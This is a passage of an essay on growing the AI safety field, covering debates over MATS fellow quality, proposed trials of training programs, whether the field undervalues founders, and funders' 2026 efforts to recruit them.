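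MATS accepted part of this in 2023, when it said that careful, sequential research would make more sense if advanced AI were further off. It expected such AI soon, so it tried to spread the work across as many people as was prudent. A short deadline makes parallel work more attractive, but it doesn't shorten the steps that have to be done in sequence, and it leaves less time to teach newcomers.

### Are fellows getting better or worse?

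Kidd returned to the concern about dilution in his 2025 post on founders and said he did not really understand it. If outreach brought in many weak applicants, he wrote, grantmakers and selective programs could keep their standards high, and forums could moderate more strictly. As a last resort, funders could slow growth. He doubted that average quality would fall, because most smart people do not yet work on AI safety, and he expected a larger field to achieve more even if average quality did fall.

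A commenter illustrated the concern with the story of "Eternal September". In 1993 new users began to join Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, faster than they could learn its customs. The commenter added that filtering takes up skilled people's time and comes too late for some promising newcomers, who learn from the people around them and can be held back by weaker local groups before they apply to MATS.

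Oliver Habryka was more pessimistic about filtering. He argued that people who think they deserve a place keep trying after a program rejects them. They learn what evaluators look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of talent less reliable, and some of them press the field to lower its standards. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

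Kidd answered that he had felt little such pressure and that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished. He thought it was "very very obvious" that the median fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and he said that half of the fellows could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival.

To support his claim, Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had all risen, though he had no charts ready. Based on his own experience, he rejected the claim about half the fellows. In his view, Habryka was seeing a shift from theoretical to empirical research, with a smaller share of Connectors but probably more of them in total.

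The acceptance rate is weak evidence for either side. Habryka replied that his argument starts from it, because a program with more applicants has more people trying to game its selection. The CodeSignal scores are also weak evidence. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 40% of the fellows MATS accepted for winter 2023–24 had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But MATS had just begun to screen people with the test, so the people it accepted would naturally have higher scores. MATS later found that the scores barely predict mentors' ratings.

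Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but the pool of mentors has changed. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted little beyond machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". By then they largely agreed that MATS had become better at finding people who can carry out experiments, but Habryka thought those people less valuable than ones who understand the danger. Ratings from mentors who had taken part in many cohorts would show whether fellows had improved by a constant standard.

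One person who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly. In their view, the eighth had fewer very impressive people, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought about whether AI could destroy humanity, though most were very concerned about it.

That is a milder picture than Habryka's, but it could still be bad news. Another commenter suggested that early cohorts varied more and so produced more people at the very top. If a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, a program can raise the average quality of its participants and still achieve less. A third commenter suggested that the change happened because people who had cared about AI safety for years had already been through the earlier cohorts.

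A MATS mentor at a recent poster session thought most of the projects were shallow. The mentor blamed incentives as much as selection, because fellows' careers benefit from easily recognized results, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking.

The former fellow's account started a separate discussion about whether understanding the danger matters. One person argued that someone can build excellent research tools without believing that AI threatens humanity. Another replied that people who do not care will tend to follow money and prestige into capabilities work. A training program cannot control what its graduates do later, so its best way to influence them is to choose people with the right motives.

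### When recruitment backfires

A commenter on the founders post saw recruitment go wrong in this way. From 2018 to 2020 they helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, recruit at its AIRCS workshops, which introduced programmers to the risks of AI. The clearest success was a participant who began the conversations uninterested in AI safety and ended them determined to work on it. A few months later, this participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

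The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But a recruiter spends only a few hours with each person and has little idea what that person will spend the following years working on. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most easily confused about what would help.

Kidd sympathized and answered with his 2% estimate for capabilities work. He first wrote that 27% were at "frontier labs", which alarmed the recruiter. Kidd then corrected himself, saying that the 27% were at for-profit companies of any kind. That was 27% of the 80% of alumni who worked on AI safety, or 22% of all alumni.

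The correction makes the story much less alarming, but Kidd drew a broader lesson from it. People in AI safety did not yet shun OpenAI at the time of the workshops, and companies that hire MATS alumni today may look just as bad later. He thought the field had to grow anyway to solve alignment in time, and accepted that some of the people it trained would do harm.

### What a randomized trial could show

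None of these figures account for what alumni would have done without MATS. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. MATS was among the most open of them. Thirty percent of its alumni said they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Kidd says Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

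A commenter with experience of global health research suggested that MATS admit one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that advanced AI might be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time, and he feared that the best would leave if MATS assigned them fellows they had not picked. He also gave reasons for running the trial: MATS might be choosing fellows badly without knowing it, and a trial might reveal a quick, cheap improvement. It could also show how fellowships compare with other ways to spend the money, or lead staff like him to do something more useful.

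The commenter replied that Kidd had partly misread the proposal, which would test the program's effect, not its selection process. The test might show, for example, that MATS gets people more jobs but not better ones, or that it keeps people out of capabilities research.

A trial of a single cohort could settle only the first kind of question. With 120 fellows and 120 rejected applicants, and about three quarters of the fellows later working in safety, it would reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points between the groups in the share working in safety. Detecting whether MATS halves the share who go into capabilities, from 4% to 2%, would require more than 1,000 people in each group.

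Thomas-Walters proposed a cheaper study that would not disrupt any cohort. MATS could compare the fellows it barely accepted with the applicants it narrowly rejected, using records it already has and public information about their careers. Since MATS cannot tell strong applicants apart very well, the two groups should be similar. Another commenter objected that a few outstanding participants account for most of a program's value, and this comparison leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

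Kidd had a deeper doubt about both designs. The outcome that matters is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and he warned that substitutes such as jobs and publications may mislead. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers still disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous. Its developers would have scored as successes either way in a study that counted safety jobs and papers.

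## Does AI safety undervalue founders?

In December 2022, well before he wrote about founders, Kidd published *Probably good projects for the AI safety ecosystem*, a list of 13 ideas. Several people at a conference in Berkeley had asked him what the field needed. He wanted a London version of MATS, a mentorship program for AI governance research, prize contests with clearly defined problems, and an organization to recruit cybersecurity researchers. He thought the London program should wait until MATS had fixed its early mistakes, and that anyone recruiting established machine learning researchers should have very skeptical people vet the proposals, in case the work sped up AI capabilities. He also thought existing projects urgently needed managers and operations staff.

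Kidd later reviewed the list and noted that many of the projects now existed. SPAR, a remote, part-time mentorship program, came close to the more flexible MATS he had wanted, though he doubted that it could offer visas. Apart Research ran hackathons, but they were mostly experimental, whereas he had wanted machine learning experts to write critiques of alignment papers. He dropped the idea of a New York hub to support Sam Bowman's research group at New York University after Bowman said the lab was not short of talent or outside support. The field evidently had some founders, though Kidd thinks its training programs and incubators came later than they should have.

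### The argument of the 2025 post

By November 2025 Kidd had come to blame the field's attitudes for driving would-be founders away. He argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that AI safety gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with founders and field-builders. He warned that the post contained "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like", declared his conflict of interest and credited ChatGPT as coauthor.

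He gave four reasons to want more founders. First, a person who recruits and trains others can add more than one person's worth of research. Second, people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, while people who start companies tend to like risk, so the field has to make an effort to attract them. Third, he thinks research brings more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founding does. Fourth, AI safety seemed about to become mainstream. Unlikely political allies had just helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US, and investors were backing AI security startups. He expected this interest and money to go to worse projects if safety-minded founders did not use them.

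Kidd traced the problem to the field's history. The founders of effective altruism and the rationalist movement were largely academics and individual technology workers, and their communities admired original thinking more than organizing people. When the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed founders, it nearly always picked ones who also did research. Grantmakers who feared rapid growth also held back some young organizations.

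He then addressed the objection that the field lacks good ideas, not people to organize the work. He thought many research agendas could already absorb more people, including AI control, interpretability and governance. If ideas were scarce, he wanted the field to make many bets through prizes, contests and programs for unusual research, which would also need people to run them. Kidd also disputed the objection that great founders succeed without help, citing the successes of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, and his own experience. Without a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that let MATS grow.

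He asked funders to issue calls specifically for new organizations and give examples of what they wanted. He asked career advisers to present founding as a major career path, and he asked shared offices to hold events for founders. He advised would-be founders to apply to an incubator, circulate a one-page pitch, and approach investors when they could see a plausible way to earn revenue.

### Do the growth figures show a shortage of founders?

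Kidd supported the multiplier argument with growth rates, some of which he later changed. In an early copy of *AI safety undervalues founders*, mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and fellow applications "even faster". In the later text, the factors are 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows. In both, "deployed research talent" grows by a factor of 1.25 a year.

He did not explain the revision. In the first version, would-be fellows were increasing faster than would-be mentors, which suggests a growing shortage of mentors. In the second, would-be mentors were increasing faster, which suggests the opposite. The number of prospective mentors rose from 87 in winter 2024–25 to 115 the following summer, equivalent to growth of about 1.7 times a year. That is between his two figures, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

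Kidd wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years:

| Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times (Kidd's figure for deployed talent) | About 6 times |
| 1.33 times | 10 times |
| 1.78 times | 100 times |

At 1.25 times a year, the field would come close to the lower goal, growing tenfold in a little over ten years instead of eight. It would reach the 9,000 researchers in Kidd's Apollo comparison in about three to six years. Only the hundredfold goal requires a dramatic change, and Kidd did not say why the field should be that large.

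The gap between applications and deployed talent is also hard to interpret. One person can apply to several programs and reapply every round, so applications can grow much faster than the number of people able to do the research. Even if all the applicants were good, something other than a lack of founders might be holding them back.

MATS now turns away most prospective mentors. If it rejects good ones because it lacks money or space, another program could use them, and the field needs founders to start one. If most of those it rejects are not good enough, a new program would also struggle to find good mentors. New organizations also need senior researchers, and may have to hire them from teams that are already short of supervisors.

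Oliver Habryka wrote that anyone who only wanted to enlarge the field could join existing organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit FAR AI, which "can consume tons of talent", although he thought the results would often be bad. Kidd doubted that a great founder would do more good there than by starting something new. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier post by the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, supports Kidd's view. The founder thought existing organizations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent. Kidd's growth rates could reflect a shortage of founders, supervisors or money, and they don't show which.

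### Can a new organization do harm?

Habryka saw the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of AI safety founders, and those companies build the kind of AI that the field worries about. He wanted many more people to start organizations, but he expected that encouraging young people to do it would mostly produce companies that sell the large AI companies "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments, which are simulated tasks on which AI models practise. He guessed that this would make things worse.

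Kidd had other examples in mind, such as Redwood Research, METR (which measures what AI models can do), and BlueDot Impact (which runs courses). He knew of two startups of the kind Habryka described, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years. He was also much more pessimistic than Kidd about seven newer organizations Kidd had praised.

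Another commenter thought these environments did more good than harm, because models that lie less in everyday work are easier to monitor for serious deception. Habryka expected most of these environments to be less useful than that. His example was a company that trains models to navigate Wikipedia, calls this safety work because it reduces made-up answers, and in practice just makes the models more capable.

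A commenter named Cleo argued that AI safety founders should avoid risk. An investor can lose no more than the investment but can gain many times as much, so it makes sense to back many risky startups and let a few successes cover the failures. In AI safety the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, so the failures can do more harm than the successes do good. Cleo also mentioned the "unilateralist's curse": if many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them may go ahead with something that the rest rightly think is harmful.

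Kidd thought a typical safety startup would struggle to do much damage because the economy already puts so much effort into making AI more capable. His exceptions were a new company building frontier AI, an advocacy group that turned people against the cause, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras.

He is probably right about most small nonprofits, which are more likely to waste money and people than to cause a disaster. But his first exception is a large one, because a single company like OpenAI could do more harm than 150 small organizations do good. Counting organizations therefore does not answer Habryka or Cleo.

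### Do founders need to be researchers?

Habryka also argued that the best organizations had founders who wrote a lot and worked out their own understanding of the problem. Unlike a business, which loses customers if its product is bad, a safety organization can carry on for years without finding out that its work is useless, so its founder has to be able to notice. He thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even attempted the kind of work it teaches.

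Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but do not need to publish research. A commenter who runs Redwood Research found the distinction between founders and researchers puzzling, since research is the main product of many safety organizations and their leaders have to understand it. Kidd agreed that researchers should generally lead research organizations. He meant that people without research skills could still found training programs, advocacy groups and companies that make useful products.

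Another commenter objected that these need expertise too, because an advocate has to know what to advocate and why. Kidd conceded that the founders of the best field-building organizations had field-building experience, such as his own years running a student group. He still thought the bar "might be surprisingly low", and noted that people straight out of college start plenty of profitable companies.

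Neel Nanda generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization. He wrote that an employee in a first job can rely on a mentor, but a founder has to make hard judgements alone and often gets no clear sign when they are wrong. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organizations were doomed, and that loudly promoting the idea to junior people was a poor way to get good founders. He was happy for newcomers to team up with experts, but struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked whether Apollo Research had started with one, the only person anyone named was its chief operating officer, and another reader found no previous AI safety work on that person's LinkedIn profile.

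Kidd replied that when he first invited Nanda to be a MATS mentor, Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience. Nanda then became one of the field's most influential mentors, and Kidd would take the same bet again. This shows that someone can learn quickly in a demanding role. But Nanda had the support of a program that other people were running, which a founder doesn't have. Since Kidd also likes the idea of pairing an operations specialist with a researcher, he and Nanda mainly disagree about how widely to advertise founding as a career.

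They also disagreed about status. Nanda thought founding an organization already brought a lot of status, at least once the organization had some momentum. The commenter from Redwood agreed more with Kidd, saying that MATS has trouble hiring because people undervalue work that multiplies the efforts of others. Both can be right if founding a research group brings prestige but running a training program does not.

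One commenter, a field-builder, described a double standard in which people welcome researchers who joined because the work is interesting or prestigious, but expect builders to be so committed that they ignore low status. The commenter knew quite a few competent builders who had left as a result.

Kidd's experience suggests that a modest effort to encourage founders can help. About a tenth of MATS alumni have founded something, and he says he did little more than give a short talk in each program and invite interested fellows to speak to him. He does not claim credit for these founders, since he expects most were already interested in founding something.

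### Who decides whether the work is useful?

One commenter described a range of founders, from organizers who want to raise an army to solve alignment to "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they can't do all the necessary work themselves. The commenter was wary of the organizers because safety nonprofits get their feedback from funders, AI companies and opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area, rather than from the market as startups do. Only Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could fund very rapid growth, and the commenter thought its outlook was close to Anthropic's. An organizer who wanted to grow fast would therefore tend to do work that suited both. The commenter preferred founders closer to the research end and doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them.

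Kidd liked the comment. He pointed to MATS's variety of mentors and its conflict-of-interest rules, and he expected a larger field to be less prone to the problem. These practices can make the research more varied, but they don't change who funds it.

The field's funding has since become a little more diverse. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 compilation that relies partly on estimates, suggests that Coefficient Giving will supply about 56% of the listed funding in 2026, down from just over 70% in 2025. But funders still depend heavily on the success of AI companies. One of the largest new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several older donors also have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how much money would be left if the leading companies lost 80% of their value.

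Venture capitalists judge founders by different criteria. A commenter warned that safety ideas that investors will fund are very hard to find, so founders may waste their effort on products that look good to investors but do nothing for safety. Kidd replied, "Maybe so!" He likes some for-profit safety companies, such as the interpretability firm Goodfire, and dislikes others.

Ralston makes the case for profit in *How profits can drive AI safety*. A former president of Y Combinator, he runs a fund that invests in safety companies, including one that develops insurance standards for AI agents. He compares these companies to cybersecurity firms, which made the internet economy possible by making it trustworthy. But he concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival. Because he invests in these companies, his concession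 is good support for the commenter's warning. Customers will pay to avoid harm to themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to reduce a risk to everyone.

### Should founders copy what already works?

One commenter agreed that AI safety undervalues building things but thought Kidd was giving founders the wrong advice. The commenter argued that the reason to start an organization is that everyone else is neglecting a problem, so nobody should found "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The commenter saw incubators, pitches and talks with investors as ways of collecting other people's opinions, which won't reveal a neglected problem if those people don't see that it is neglected.

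Kidd found that circulating pitches exposes blind spots, and he said many founders and funders have long lists of things they want built. He also defended copying existing organizations. He counted only three or four decent-sized organizations testing AI models for safety, which is few for the number of models and dangers. A new one could specialize in biological risks, for example, or in AI's ability to manipulate people.

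Another commenter made a stronger case for founders, arguing that an organization might not exist without its founder, whereas an employee should be compared with the next-best candidate for the job. If an idea is obvious and money is available, someone else will probably start a similar organization soon, and the first founder only saves some time. But a founder may account for nearly everything the organization achieves if nobody else has noticed the problem, so the argument works best for the kind of founder Kidd's critic wanted.

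### What has changed since the post

Some support for founders already existed when Kidd wrote. Catalyze Impact, whose board he later joined, had taken eleven organizations through its pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25. One reader of his post doubted that founding was still undervalued, because there seemed to be "a lot in the space these days".

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was still looking for founders around the time of Kidd's post. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, its head of AI governance wrote that most useful activities had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. Examples included better ways to track AI incidents and technology for verifying international AI treaties. The funder had begun to plan organizations itself and then search for people to lead them. This supports Kidd's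 claim of a shortage and partly answers the critic who thought nobody could find neglected problems by asking around.

Kidd made the case for founders again in BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, where he describes realizing that he could do more good by building infrastructure than by publishing papers. He also kept sending the same links to potential founders, and suggested that someone publish them. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) announced the resulting public page that April in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*. It lists incubators, investors, guides and "fiscal sponsors", which are charities that handle money and legal matters for new projects.

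In May 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving described a different shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Donors hoped to give tens of billions of dollars over several years, but few people could assess projects or recruit founders. Finding a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, and Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this work. A commenter replied that five existing organizations, including MATS, could each put another $10 million to good use immediately. The grantmaker answered that some might not meet the funder's standard for the best use of money and that others were waiting for staff to review them. If the shortage of reviewers is the main problem, more founders will at first only lengthen the wait for review.

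More programs for founders followed that summer and autumn. *Find funding fast* announced Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups. Manifund, where Kidd is a regrantor, helps run Surplus, which had raised $1.5 million for its first group. MATS began to offer places with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, where fellows may help plan new organizations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

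The biggest change came in September, when Coefficient Giving opened its first call for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* promises a team of talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can apply for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, and the largest grants can exceed $200 million. The funder can afford this because its giving to technical AI safety, security and field-building has grown from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving had recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

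This closely matches what Kidd had asked funders to do, although his post may not have influenced it. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* introduces a list of projects the funder wants and acknowledges that others may already be working on some of them, which fits Kidd's view that the field has room for similar organizations. But Coefficient Giving also shares several of his critics' concerns. It warns founders that they will get little feedback and that revenue may not track their impact. It strongly recommends that they first talk to anyone already working on the problem, because starting a team inside an existing organization may be a better option.

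It is now hard to argue that the field's largest funder undervalues founders, but it says there are still more promising projects than people to work on them. Money and attention can change within a year, but if Nanda is right that good founders first need experience in the field, the number of good founders will grow more slowly.
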